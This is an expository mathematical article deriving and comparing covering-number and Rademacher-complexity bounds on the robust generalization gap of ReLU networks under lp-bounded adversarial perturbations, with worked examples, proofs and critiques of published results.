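# Covering-number bounds on the worst-case loss of ReLU networks under adversarial perturbation

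## The worst-case loss, its generalization gap and covering numbers

A neural network that classifies photographs correctly can change its answer when someone shifts each pixel by an amount too small to notice. The shifted images are called adversarial examples. The usual defence, adversarial training, searches for the most harmful shift of each training image and fits the network to the result. This defence works far better on the training images than on new ones. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the network misclassified 0.02% of its training images and 58.92% of the test images.

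A covering-number bound is a proven limit on the generalization gap that doesn't require testing on new images. It is derived by counting the essentially different worst-case losses that a class of networks can produce. If that number is moderate, a low worst-case loss on many training examples is unlikely to be luck.

### The network, the attack and the gap

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe a feedforward network as a chain of affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) with a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, acting on each coordinate in between. The classes studied below drop the added vectors and use the activation ρ(t) = max(t, 0), known as ReLU. A network with L layers is then

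f(x) = W_L ρ(W_(L−1) ρ(… ρ(W_1 x) …)).

The input x has d coordinates. The matrix W_j has one row for each of the m_j units in layer j and one column for each unit in the previous layer. With K classes, the network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, one output is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The attacker may replace x by any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖v‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |vᵢ|ᵖ, and ‖v‖∞ is the largest |vᵢ|. The number ε is the attack radius. The adversarial loss is the most damage the attacker can do:

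h̃(x, y) = max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }.

The robust population risk, Risk(f), is the expected worst-case loss on a fresh example from the data distribution. The robust empirical risk, Risk_n(f), is the average worst-case loss over the n training examples, and adversarial training is designed to minimize it. The robust generalization gap is Risk(f) − Risk_n(f).

A small gap does not by itself show that a network is robust. Xiao and colleagues also trained VGG-19 in the ordinary way, and that network failed on 100% of attacked images in both training and test, so its gap was zero. The theory concerns the exact maximum of the loss, whereas the measured figures come from a search for a harmful x′ that may miss the worst one. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) point out in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that computing the maximum exactly is hard even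 for one hidden layer, because it means maximising a non-concave function over a ball. Xiao and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps uphill in the loss and then returns to the ball, with 40 steps at test time. The true worst-case errors are therefore at least as high as the reported ones.

### Rademacher complexity bounds the gap

Collect the adversarial losses of all networks in the class into one set of functions, H̃, the adversarial loss class. Now flip a fair coin for each training example, giving signs σ₁, …, σₙ equal to +1 or −1. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is

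Rad(H̃) = E_σ sup { (1/n) Σ σᵢ h̃(xᵢ, yᵢ) : h̃ in H̃ },

the average, over coin flips, of the best correlation that any member of the class achieves with the signs. A class with a single member scores zero, since a fixed function has no correlation with coin flips on average. A class that can produce every pattern of losses 0 and 1 on the sample picks loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, which happens on half the examples, and scores 1/2.

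The theorem needs one condition, a bounded loss. Suppose ℓ takes values between 0 and T. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every network f in the class satisfies

Risk(f) ≤ Risk_n(f) + 2 Rad(H̃) + 3T √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof starts with the largest generalization gap over the class. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most T/n, so a standard concentration inequality keeps it within T√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its expectation with probability at least 1 − δ/2. That expectation is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity, which follows from comparing the sample with a second, imaginary sample and swapping examples between the two at random. The complexity also changes by at most T/n when one example is replaced, so we can use its value on the actual sample instead of its expected value by adding a second deviation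 term of the same size. The factor of two doubles this second term, so the deviation terms add up to 3T√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Nothing in this argument looks inside the functions. Yin and colleagues obtain the adversarial version as a direct corollary of the ordinary one, because the adversarial loss is one more function of (x, y) and lies in the same range. (They print the middle term with an additional factor T; rescaling the loss to lie between 0 and 1 shows that it is unnecessary.)

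The confidence term is small, about 0.022 for n = 50,000, T = 1 and δ = 0.01, so the bound on the gap depends mainly on Rad(H̃). For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem is informative only if Rad(H̃) is below 1/2. Bounding the gap by the Rademacher complexity loses little if one wants a guarantee for all networks in the class at once, since Yin and colleagues recall a converse result that the largest gap in a class is at least of the order of its Rademacher complexity. However, training reaches only some of those networks, and the theorem does not take this into account.

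### Lipschitz constants and matrix norms

A function g is Λ-Lipschitz if ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ Λ‖u − v‖ for all u and v; the smallest such Λ is its Lipschitz constant. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. A matrix's Lipschitz constant depends on the vector norms used, which is one reason the literature uses so many matrix norms. The table lists five that recur, and its last two columns give their values for the m × m identity and the m × m matrix whose entries all equal 1/m.

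| Norm of W_j | Definition | Identity | All entries 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral (bound s_j) | largest factor by which W_j stretches a Euclidean length | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius (bound M_j) | square root of the sum of squared entries | √m | 1 |
| (1,∞) | largest ℓ1 norm of a row | 1 | 1 |
| (2,1) | sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows | m | √m |
| Entrywise ℓ1 (bound a_j) | sum of the absolute values of the entries | m | m |

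The spectral, Frobenius, (2,1) and entrywise ℓ1 norms of a matrix are listed here from smallest to largest, with ties possible. The spectral norm of W_j is its Lipschitz constant in Euclidean length, so a ReLU network is Lipschitz in Euclidean length with constant at most s₁s₂⋯s_L. Such products appear in every bound for deep networks. The (1,∞) norm is the Lipschitz constant of W_j when vectors are measured by their largest coordinate.

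Both matrices in the table have spectral norm 1, but their other norms differ by factors of up to √m. Because two bounds may use different norms, the one that looks better on paper may look worse for a particular trained network. Notation also varies between papers. Yin and colleagues compute group norms over columns, so the table's (2,1) norm of W_j is the (2,1) norm of its transpose in their paper.

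### Covers, and how to measure distance on a sample

A class of networks is infinite, but coin flips are easiest to handle for finite sets, so we approximate the class with a finite cover. A set C is a ζ-cover of a class if every member of the class lies within distance ζ of some element of C. The covering number N(ζ) is the size of the smallest ζ-cover. For example, the interval from −M to M needs about M/ζ points, spaced 2ζ apart.

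The number of points needed to cover a ball grows exponentially with the dimension P. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses the standard estimate that a ball of radius R, in any norm, has a ζ-cover of at most (3R/ζ)ᴾ points. A largest possible set of points in the ball with all pairwise distances above ζ is a ζ-cover, because otherwise another point could be added. Balls of radius ζ/2 around these points do not overlap and all lie inside a ball of radius R + ζ/2. Comparing volumes, there are at most (1 + 2R/ζ)ᴾ points, which is at most (3R/ζ)ᴾ when ζ ≤ R.

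For functions one has to say what distance means. Only the values on the sample enter the Rademacher complexity, so the natural choice is

‖h‖ₛ = √( (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, yᵢ)² ),

the root mean square of the values. This is the convention of Xiao and colleagues and the one in force from here on. Other papers leave out the factor 1/n, which makes every distance √n times larger. For 50,000 examples that is a factor of 224, and anyone who takes a covering number from one paper and an integral from another can gain or lose it by accident. The size of the data gives the convention away. A bound that contains ‖X‖_F/n, where X is the matrix with all n inputs as its columns, comes from the version without 1/n. If every input has Euclidean length at most B, then ‖X‖_F ≤ B√n, and the expression becomes the familiar B/√n.

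### From covering numbers to Rademacher complexity

A single cover gives a first bound on Rad. Suppose the class contains the zero function and all its members satisfy ‖h‖ₛ ≤ R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, replacing each function by its nearest neighbour in a ζ-cover drawn from the class changes its correlation with the signs by at most ζ. The cover is finite, so Massart's lemma bounds the expected largest correlation over it by R√(2 ln N(ζ)/n). Hence Rad ≤ ζ + R√(2 ln N(ζ)/n) for every ζ > 0.

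Dudley's integral improves on this by using covers at all radii together. It approximates each function first by a member of a coarse cover and then corrects the approximation with finer and finer ones. The fine covers are large, but the corrections they supply are small. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, the sum of all the corrections gives

Rad ≤ inf over α ≥ 0 of { 8α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ζ)) dζ }, with ζ running from α to R.

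The upper limit is half the diameter of the class, which is at most R here. Two forms of N(ζ) are common.

Suppose first that ln N(ζ) ≤ P ln(3R/ζ), as for a ball in P dimensions. Take α = 0 and substitute ζ = Rt. The integral becomes R√P times the integral of √(ln(3/t)) from 0 to 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz that last integral is at most the square root of ∫ ln(3/t) dt = ln 3 + 1, or about 1.45. So

Rad ≤ 17.4 R √(P/n).

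This form arises when one covers the weights themselves, so P is the number of weights. One layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so with 50,000 examples √(P/n) is already 2.3, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the guarantee is vacuous unless R is tiny. The constant from Dudley's integral is also large. A single cover at ζ = R/√n gives a leading term of R√(P/n) times √(2 ln(3√n)), which has an extra logarithmic factor but is only 3.6 R√(P/n) at n = 50,000. In this first case, Dudley's integral removes the logarithmic factor but gives a larger bound at any realistic sample size.

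The other form is ln N(ζ) ≤ R²C/ζ², where C does not grow with the number of weights, or does so only through a logarithm. The square root is R√C/ζ, whose integral from 0 diverges, so the cut-off α now has work to do. From α to R the integral equals R√C ln(R/α). With α = R/√n,

Rad ≤ (R/√n) (8 + 6√C ln n),

which is of order R√C ln n/√n. Here the integral changes the rate itself, because the best single cover would give only n^(−1/4). The theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for the ordinary loss of deep networks, which Yin and colleagues restate, is of this kind, and the factor ln n in it is the trace of the cut-off. With the constants above and n = 50,000, the second form beats the first when C is below roughly 7% of P.

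### How large a perturbed input can be

Every bound contains the size of the inputs, and an attack makes inputs larger. Let B bound the Euclidean length of the clean inputs and B̃ that of the perturbed ones. The triangle inequality gives B̃ ≤ B + max ‖v‖₂, where v runs over the perturbations with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε. If p ≤ 2, then ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖ₚ, with equality when v has a single nonzero coordinate. If p > 2, Hölder's inequality gives ‖v‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) ‖v‖ₚ, with equality when all coordinates have the same magnitude. Together,

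B̃ ≤ B + max{1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)} ε.

An ℓ2 attack of radius ε increases the input's ℓ2 norm by at most ε, whatever the dimension d. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can increase it by up to √d·ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3072 and √d ≈ 55.4. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so the attack adds at most 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 to the norm. An image whose pixel values have root mean square 1/2 has norm 27.7, so the increase is at most about 6%.

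Xiao and colleagues instead measure both the clean inputs and the perturbation in the ℓp norm and multiply the whole sum by the dimension factor. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, this gives up to 55.4 × (1 + 8/255) = 57.2. If B is 27.7, the version above gives 29.5, about half as much. The advantage disappears if the data contain an almost white image, since B then approaches 55.4. When the (1,∞) norm of the weights is bounded, the relevant size of an input is its largest coordinate, and the dimension factor drops out because the largest coordinate of x′ is at most ‖x‖ₚ + ε for every p.

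The difficulty is in covering H̃ in the first place. The attack's effect on input length matters little, since a 6% longer input raises a bound proportional to B̃ by only 6%.

### The question left open in 2018

For a linear classifier f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with label y equal to +1 or −1, the attacker's best choice lowers y⟨w, x⟩ by exactly ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This removes the maximum from the formula, so the usual tools apply. Khim and Loh (2019, first circulated in 2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, and Yin and colleagues both proved bounds for linear classifiers this way. A deep network has no such formula, so both groups used a surrogate loss, which has no inner maximum and is never smaller than the adversarial loss. Khim and Loh let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for every path through the network. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and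 colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution bounds the damage from above.

A generalization bound for a surrogate loss gives a valid bound on the robust risk, but it does not show that the robust generalization gap is small. Applied to the surrogate, the theorem shows that Risk(f) is at most the average surrogate loss on the training data, plus twice the surrogate's Rademacher complexity, plus the confidence term. Adversarial training makes Risk_n(f) small, but the surrogate training loss can stay large. If the adversarial training loss is 0.01 and the surrogate training loss is 0.6, the bound on the risk is at least 0.6 however small the complexity is, so it still allows a gap of 0.59.

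Yin and colleagues called generalization under attack "still wide open" for deep networks. Khim and Loh mentioned a covering-number analysis of their transformed functions as future work, but it would have had the same defect as the surrogate. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the preprint of the paper by Xiao and colleagues, presents its result as the first bound for the adversarial loss of deep networks itself. The proof had to bound the difference between two networks' adversarial losses, which is difficult because each network has its own worst perturbation of the same image. The difference therefore compares the networks at different points, whereas a cover of the weights controls only differences at a common point.

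## Comparing two networks at one perturbed input

The standard proofs for ordinary losses work layer by layer on a fixed set of training inputs, so they fail when each network has its own worst inputs. A short lemma about maxima lets us compare two networks at the same perturbed input, but the layer-by-layer argument still does not apply in its original form.

### Where the layer-by-layer proofs break

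Layer peeling bounds the Rademacher complexity of networks with L layers in terms of that of networks with L − 1 layers. This complexity is the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over networks f, averaged over random signs σᵢ. Each network can be written as f(xᵢ) = W_L ρ(f′(xᵢ)), where f′ consists of the first L − 1 layers. Pulling out W_L contributes a factor of M_L and removing the ReLU contributes a factor of 2, leaving the same expression for the shorter networks. Repeating this down to the first layer gives a bound of order 2ᴸ B M₁M₂⋯M_L/√n.

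*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* repeats this calculation with an attacker. Let xᵢ*(f) be the allowed version of xᵢ that is worst for the network f. Removing W_L and the ReLU leaves the sum Σ σᵢ f′(xᵢ*(f)), where f′ is the shorter network. To continue, the induction needs Σ σᵢ f′(xᵢ*(f′)), but the inputs that are worst for f′ generally differ from those that are worst for f. The remaining sum also still depends on W_L through xᵢ*(f).

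The problem already appears in a network with one input and one hidden unit. Let f(x) = W₂ ρ(W₁x) with W₁ = 1, x = 1 and attack radius 0.5, and suppose the correct label is +1, so the attacker wants a low score. The worst input is 0.5 if W₂ = 1 and 1.5 if W₂ = −1. The hidden unit outputs this input unchanged in both cases, so the first layer's output at the worst input depends on a weight in the second layer.

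The covering proof has the same problem. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) covers the outputs of a network on the training sample as follows.

1. Put the n training inputs into the columns of a matrix X₀. Choose finitely many matrices Ŵ₁ such that every product W₁X₀ lies within ζ₁ of some Ŵ₁X₀.
2. Apply the ReLU to each chosen product. Each result X̂₁ approximates what some network in the class feeds into its second layer.
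3. For each X̂₁ separately, choose finitely many matrices Ŵ₂ such that every W₂X̂₁ lies within ζ₂ of some Ŵ₂X̂₁.
4. Continue in this way up to layer L.

Here the distance between two matrices is the root mean square of the distances between their columns. If layer j never needs more than N_j matrices, the whole cover has at most N₁N₂⋯N_L elements, so the logarithms add up. To bound the error, let D_j be the distance between the true output X_j of layer j and its approximation X̂_j. Since the ReLU is 1-Lipschitz,

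D_j ≤ ‖W_j(X_(j−1) − X̂_(j−1))‖ + ‖(W_j − Ŵ_j)X̂_(j−1)‖ ≤ s_j D_(j−1) + ζ_j.

With D₀ = 0, this gives D_L ≤ Σ ζ_j s_(j+1)⋯s_L. An error made in layer j grows by a factor of at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers after it.

The cover is small because it approximates only the products W_jX̂_(j−1), and not the matrices W_j themselves. If W_j has (2,1) norm at most b and the columns of X̂_(j−1) have root mean square length at most r, then Bartlett and colleagues' covering lemma gives

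ln N_j ≤ ⌈b²r²/ζ_j²⌉ ln(2m_j m_(j−1)).

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the logarithm on the right is about 13.2, whereas a cover of the weight matrix itself has 262,144 in the exponent. The dependence on layer size is weaker because Bartlett and colleagues build each cover element from the data, by averaging a few simple matrices that each contain one rescaled row of X̂_(j−1) and zeros elsewhere.

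So each layer's cover requires an input matrix that is known before the cover is built. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) identify two steps where an attack makes this matrix unavailable. In step 1, the set to cover becomes the set of products W₁X*(f), where the columns of X*(f) are the worst inputs for f. Because X*(f) varies with W₁, the covering lemma has no fixed input matrix. In step 3, the matrix that enters the second layer depends, through the attack, on W₂ and every later weight matrix, none of which the procedure has chosen yet.

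### The lemma and its proof

Fix an example (x, y), and let U(x) be the set of inputs the attacker may use in place of x. Let h₁ and h₂ be the ordinary losses of two networks, and let x₁* and x₂* be points in U(x) that maximize h₁(·, y) and h₂(·, y), respectively. The adversarial losses are then h̃₁(x, y) = h₁(x₁*, y) and h̃₂(x, y) = h₂(x₂*, y).

The lemma states that there is a point x̄ in U(x) with

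|h̃₁(x, y) − h̃₂(x, y)| ≤ |h₁(x̄, y) − h₂(x̄, y)|.

One can take x̄ = x₁* if h̃₁(x, y) ≥ h̃₂(x, y), and x̄ = x₂* otherwise. The proof treats these two cases separately and omits y from the notation because it is the same throughout.

*Case 1: h₁(x₁*) ≥ h₂(x₂*).* Since x₂* maximises h₂, we have h₂(x₂*) ≥ h₂(x₁*). Therefore

0 ≤ h₁(x₁*) − h₂(x₂*) ≤ h₁(x₁*) − h₂(x₁*).

Both differences are nonnegative, so the inequality also holds for their absolute values, and x̄ = x₁* works.

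*Case 2: h₁(x₁*) < h₂(x₂*).* Since x₁* maximises h₁, we have h₁(x₁*) ≥ h₁(x₂*). Therefore

0 < h₂(x₂*) − h₁(x₁*) ≤ h₂(x₂*) − h₁(x₂*),

and x̄ = x₂* works.

The comparison uses x̄, the worst input for the network with the larger adversarial loss. The other network may have a lower loss at x̄ than at its own worst input, which can only widen the difference. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* introduces the name "intermediate adversarial example" for x̄. The name is slightly misleading, because x̄ is one of the two worst inputs, not a point between them.

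With two classes, it is often easier to compare scores than losses. Suppose the loss is φ(y f(x′)), where φ is non-increasing. The attacker minimises the score y f(x′), and the adversarial loss is φ of the minimum score. The lemma also holds for these minima, because we can apply it to −y f. Here x̄ is the input that minimises the score of the network with the lower minimum. If φ is Λ-Lipschitz, the adversarial losses differ by at most Λ times the difference between the minimum scores.

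### A worked example

Suppose the input x = (1, 2) has label +1, and two linear classifiers have weights w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −0.5). An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5 can move each coordinate by up to 0.5, so U(x) is a square with side length 1 centred at x. The attacker lowers the score of w₁ the most by decreasing both coordinates, which gives (0.5, 1.5), and lowers the score of w₂ the most by decreasing the first coordinate and increasing the second, which gives (0.5, 2.5).

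| Input | Score of w₁ | Score of w₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the clean input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.5, 1.5), worst for w₁ | 2 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| (0.5, 2.5), worst for w₂ | 3 | −0.75 | 3.75 |

The worst-case scores are 2 for w₁ and −0.75 for w₂, so they differ by 2.75. Since w₂ has the lower score, the rule selects its worst input, (0.5, 2.5). The scores at that input differ by 3.75, which is more than 2.75, as the lemma requires. At the worst input for w₁ they differ by only 2.25, so using that input instead would have given a false inequality.

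The clean input would also have worked in this example, since 3 is more than 2.75, but it does not always work. At the same x, the weights (2, −1) and (0, 0) both give a clean score of 0. The attacker can lower the first score to −1.5 but cannot change the second. Two classifiers that agree on the clean training data can therefore have quite different worst-case scores, so a cover that is accurate only on the clean data may fail to cover the adversarial losses.

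### From one comparison to a cover

The point x̄ depends on both networks, so a proof usually cannot say where it is. Replacing the difference at x̄ by the largest difference over the perturbation set gets round this:

|h̃₁(x, y) − h̃₂(x, y)| ≤ max { |h₁(x′, y) − h₂(x′, y)| : x′ in U(x) }.

If we measure distance by the largest difference over the perturbation set, passing from losses to adversarial losses never increases it.

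The inequality above lets us convert covers of ordinary losses into covers of adversarial losses. Suppose C is a finite set of ordinary losses, and for every h in the class there is some c in C with |h(x′, yᵢ) − c(x′, yᵢ)| ≤ ζ for every training example i and every x′ in U(xᵢ). By the inequality, h̃ and c̃ differ by at most ζ on each training example, so their root mean square distance is also at most ζ. The functions c̃ therefore form a ζ-cover of the adversarial loss class H̃, with no more elements than C.

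The same c must be close to h at every perturbed input. It is not enough for each input to have its own accurate element of C. For example, suppose the attacker has two allowed inputs and the loss h is 0 at both. Let C consist of two functions, one with values 0 and 1 at these inputs and the other with values 1 and 0. At each input, one of the two functions equals h, but both have adversarial loss 1, while h has adversarial loss 0.

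For this reason, the lemma is not enough to make the procedure of Bartlett and colleagues work unchanged. Their cover is accurate on one fixed matrix of inputs, but we know the points x̄ᵢ only after choosing the cover element to compare with. A cover of the weight matrices avoids the problem, because two nearby matrices give nearby outputs on every input of bounded length. Bartlett and colleagues note that this introduces the number of parameters as a factor, as in an older proof for ordinary losses. Other proofs use a finite list of perturbations, or sparse weight matrices that are accurate on all inputs that can reach a layer.

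*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the argument with a single weight w between −M and M and a single training input of size B. For two weights, the lemma bounds the difference between the worst-case scores by |w₁ − w₂|·|x̄|, and |x̄| is at most B + ε. A grid of weights with spacing 2ζ/(B + ε) is therefore a ζ-cover. It has about M(B + ε)/ζ points, compared with about MB/ζ for the ordinary scores. The argument recovers the known bounds for linear classifiers without any formula for the attack.

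The count is slightly too high. For x = B with label +1 and B ≥ ε, positive weights give worst-case scores from 0 to M(B − ε), and negative weights give scores from −M(B + ε) to 0. Together these scores fill an interval of length 2MB, the same length as without an attack, so about MB/ζ points would be enough. The lemma overestimates this number by a factor of 1 + ε/B because it assumes the attacker can push the input away from zero for every weight, although for positive weights the attack moves it towards zero.

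The inequality predates its use for deep networks under attack. Bartlett and colleagues prove a version for finite maxima to handle max-pooling, an operation in image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each patch. They show that max-pooling is 1-Lipschitz when the patches do not overlap. Similarly, an attacker selects the largest loss over all perturbed copies of an image.

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, also rely on such an inequality. They describe an attack as a change in the data distribution: if every input moves to its worst perturbation, the adversarial risk becomes the ordinary risk under the new distribution. That distribution depends on the network, so the standard theory does not apply to it directly. Tu and colleagues consider instead the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the original, which limits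 how far the data may move on average. This leads to functions of the form

max { f(z′) − λ d(z, z′) : z′ an example },

where f is an ordinary loss and the second term is a penalty for distance. For a fixed λ, two such functions differ by no more than the largest difference between their losses f, so a cover of the ordinary losses carries over.

However, Tu and colleagues do not bound the robust generalization gap this way. A limit on the average movement lets some examples move much further than others, so the loss under the worst distribution can be higher than the loss when an attacker may move each input by at most ε. The training quantity in their bound can therefore exceed the adversarial training loss, a defect shared by surrogate losses.

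### Which attacks the lemma covers

The proof requires the set U(x) to be the same for both networks, so that the worst input for one can also be used against the other. It also requires each loss to reach its maximum on that set. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* assumes that U(x) is compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded) and that the losses are continuous in the input, which guarantees that the maximum is reached. Both assumptions hold for a ReLU network with a continuous loss under an ℓp attack.

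The proof does not use a norm, convexity or a formula for the worst input, so U(x) could contain all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees, or a list of twenty altered copies. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues state the lemma for an arbitrary perturbation set, which is slightly too general because a loss may have no maximum on the set. For example, let U(x) be the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, with losses h₁(x′) = x′ and h₂(x′) = 0. Their least upper bounds differ by 1, but the losses differ by less than 1 at every point in U(x), so no x̄ exists. Covering arguments still work in this case, because the difference between the least upper bounds is at most the least upper bound of the pointwise differences.

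An attack that stops short of the maximum is a more serious matter, since the proof used the maximality of x₁* and x₂*. Consider an attacker who may move a single number x = 0 anywhere between −1 and 1, and the losses

h_t(x′) = 0.1 + 2ρ(x′ − 0.5) + t x′

for t = 0.01 and t = −0.01. At every allowed input the two losses differ by at most 0.02. Now let the attack take one step of length 1 in the direction in which the loss increases at x = 0, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does. The slope at 0 is t. For t = 0.01 the attack goes to 1 and finds a loss of 1.11. For t = −0.01 it goes to −1 and finds a loss of 0.11. The losses found by the attack differ by 1, and no allowed input exists at which the ordinary losses differ by anything close to that. The true maxima, 1.11 and 1.09, both occur at x′ = 1 and differ by 0.02, in agreement with the lemma.

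Bounds for the FGSM loss therefore need another way to prevent small changes in the weights from making the attack jump. Gao and Wang assumed that the gradient of the loss has size at least κ at every input. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* points out that κ then appears in the denominator of their bound, which grows without limit as κ goes to 0. In the example above, the slope at 0 has size only 0.01, and its sign determines the direction of the attack.

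If the attack finds a loss within η of the true adversarial loss for both networks, then the losses it finds differ by at most η more than the adversarial losses do. In the example, the attack on the second network falls short by 1.09 − 0.11 = 0.98, so the bound is 0.02 + 0.98 = 1, which is exactly the observed difference.

The lemma still applies to an attack that tries a fixed list of perturbations and keeps the most harmful one, because the attack finds the exact maximum over that smaller set. Projected gradient descent has no fixed list, since it chooses its points using the gradients of the network it attacks. Its shortfall η is usually unknown, which matters when computing a bound from measured training losses.

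## Networks with one hidden layer

Two years after the surrogate bounds, *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* bounded the adversarial loss of a nonlinear network directly. The paper treats two-class problems, first for a single ReLU unit and then for networks with one hidden layer. For these networks, it proves a general theorem by covering the weights, which introduces a factor of about the square root of the number of weights into the bound. A second theorem replaces this factor with two counts obtained from a description of the worst perturbation.

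These results all concern worst-case scores, the minimum of y f(x′) over the allowed inputs x′. If the loss is a non-increasing Λ-Lipschitz function of the score, the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case loss is at most Λ times that of the worst-case scores. A loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the score rises from 0 to a margin γ has Λ = 1/γ.

### A single ReLU unit

Take f(x) = ρ(⟨w, x⟩) with ‖w‖ᵣ ≤ ω, where r may differ from the exponent p of the attack. Because the ReLU never decreases as its argument grows, the attacker treats the unit like a linear classifier, pushing ⟨w, x′⟩ down if the label is +1 and up if it is −1. Either way ⟨w, x′⟩ can move by ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the worst-case score is

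y ρ(⟨w, x⟩ − yε‖w‖_q).

Contraction removes the ReLU, since it is 1-Lipschitz, and leaves the worst-case scores of a linear classifier. Their correlation with the random signs has a clean part and a part equal to −ε‖w‖_q times the average sign. The average sign has expected size at most 1/√n, and the best w exploits it only when it is negative, which is half the time. The norm ‖w‖_q is at most ωD, where D = max{1, d^(1 − 1/p − 1/r)}. For Euclidean weights (r = 2) and clean inputs of length at most B, this gives

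Rad ≤ (ω/√n)(B + εD/2).

The paper's version also drops from the clean part every example with label +1 and ‖x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The attacker can move such an input to the origin, where every unit outputs 0, so these examples have the same worst-case score for all w.

For an ℓ∞ attack and weights bounded in the Euclidean norm, D = √d. Keeping D at 1 requires 1/p + 1/r ≥ 1, which for an ℓ∞ attack means bounding the weights in ℓ1. The paper recommends choosing a regulariser that meets this condition. Even when D = √d, the term εD/2 is small for images. With the CIFAR-10 values used earlier, it is 0.87, or 3% of B.

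The paper also proves a lower bound. Fix a direction v with ‖v‖ᵣ = 1 and let the unit choose only its size along v. If the signs correlate positively with the unit's outputs it takes size ω, and otherwise 0. The complexity is therefore at least

(ω/(2√2 n)) √( Σ (⟨v, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢε‖v‖_q)² ),

with the sum over the examples for which the bracket is positive. Suppose all images have mean pixel value 0.4 and root mean square 0.5, and the two labels are equally common. Taking all entries of v equal gives a lower bound of 7.9ω/√n, while the upper bound is 28.6ω/√n. The two are within a factor of four here, but the paper leaves open how close they are in general.

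### What a hidden layer changes

The network class consists of

f(x) = Σ u_j ρ(⟨w_j, x⟩), with ‖u‖₁ ≤ a and ‖w_j‖ᵣ ≤ ω,

where j runs over the m hidden units. Without an attack, this class is hardly more complex than a single unit. For fixed hidden weights, the correlation with the random signs is linear in u, so it is largest when u puts all its weight on one unit. Allowing either sign for that weight costs a factor of at most 2, and for r = 2 the complexity is at most 2aωB/√n, whatever the width.

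Under attack, the score is no longer linear in u. For example, the network f(x′) = ½ρ(x′) + ½ρ(−x′) equals |x′|/2. For the single input x = 0 with label −1 and attack radius 1, the attacker wants a high output and can reach at most 1/2. The attacker can drive either unit to 1, but only at opposite ends of the interval, so adding the units' separate worst cases gives 1 instead of 1/2. Khim and Loh's surrogate allows such separate perturbations.

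### The general theorem

The general theorem holds for any Lipschitz activation with ρ(0) = 0, but the proof below is for the ReLU. Let B̃ be the largest norm of a perturbed input in the norm dual to ℓᵣ (the Euclidean norm if r = 2). The paper estimates B̃ by D(maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖ₚ + ε). Every score is then at most R = aωB̃ in absolute value.

1. *Cover the weights.* Choose finitely many output vectors so that every allowed u is within ℓ1 distance δ₁ of one of them, and finitely many hidden vectors so that every allowed w_j is within ℓᵣ distance δ₂ of one of them. By the volume estimate, (3a/δ₁)ᵐ output vectors and (3ω/δ₂)ᵈ hidden vectors are enough. Each network in the cover combines one output vector with m hidden vectors, so the cover has at most (3a/δ₁)ᵐ(3ω/δ₂)ᵐᵈ networks.

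2. *Bound the change in the worst-case score.* Compare a network with its nearest neighbour in the cover at the single input x̄ supplied by the comparison lemma. Replacing the hidden weights changes the score there by at most Σ|u_j|·δ₂B̃ ≤ aδ₂B̃. Replacing the output weights changes it by at most δ₁ωB̃. The worst-case scores therefore differ by at most (aδ₂ + ωδ₁)B̃.

3. *Apply Massart's lemma to the cover.* Set δ₁ = a/(2√n) and δ₂ = ω/(2√n). The change in step 2 is then at most R/√n, and the cover has at most (6√n)^(m(d+1)) members.

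Adding the approximation error to Massart's bound gives

Rad ≤ (R/√n) (1 + √( m(d + 1) ln(36n) )).

The network has m(d + 1) weights, and this number appears in the bound because each weight multiplies the size of the cover by 6√n. The logarithm comes from the same factor of 6√n, since the cover must become finer as the sample grows.

The paper's statements of the theorem differ slightly from this one. The main text has log(36) where the proof gives ln(36n), and the missing n matters. The appendix has log(9n). The paper also miscounts the output weights as d instead of m, which turns m(d + 1) into d(m + 1) but hardly matters here.

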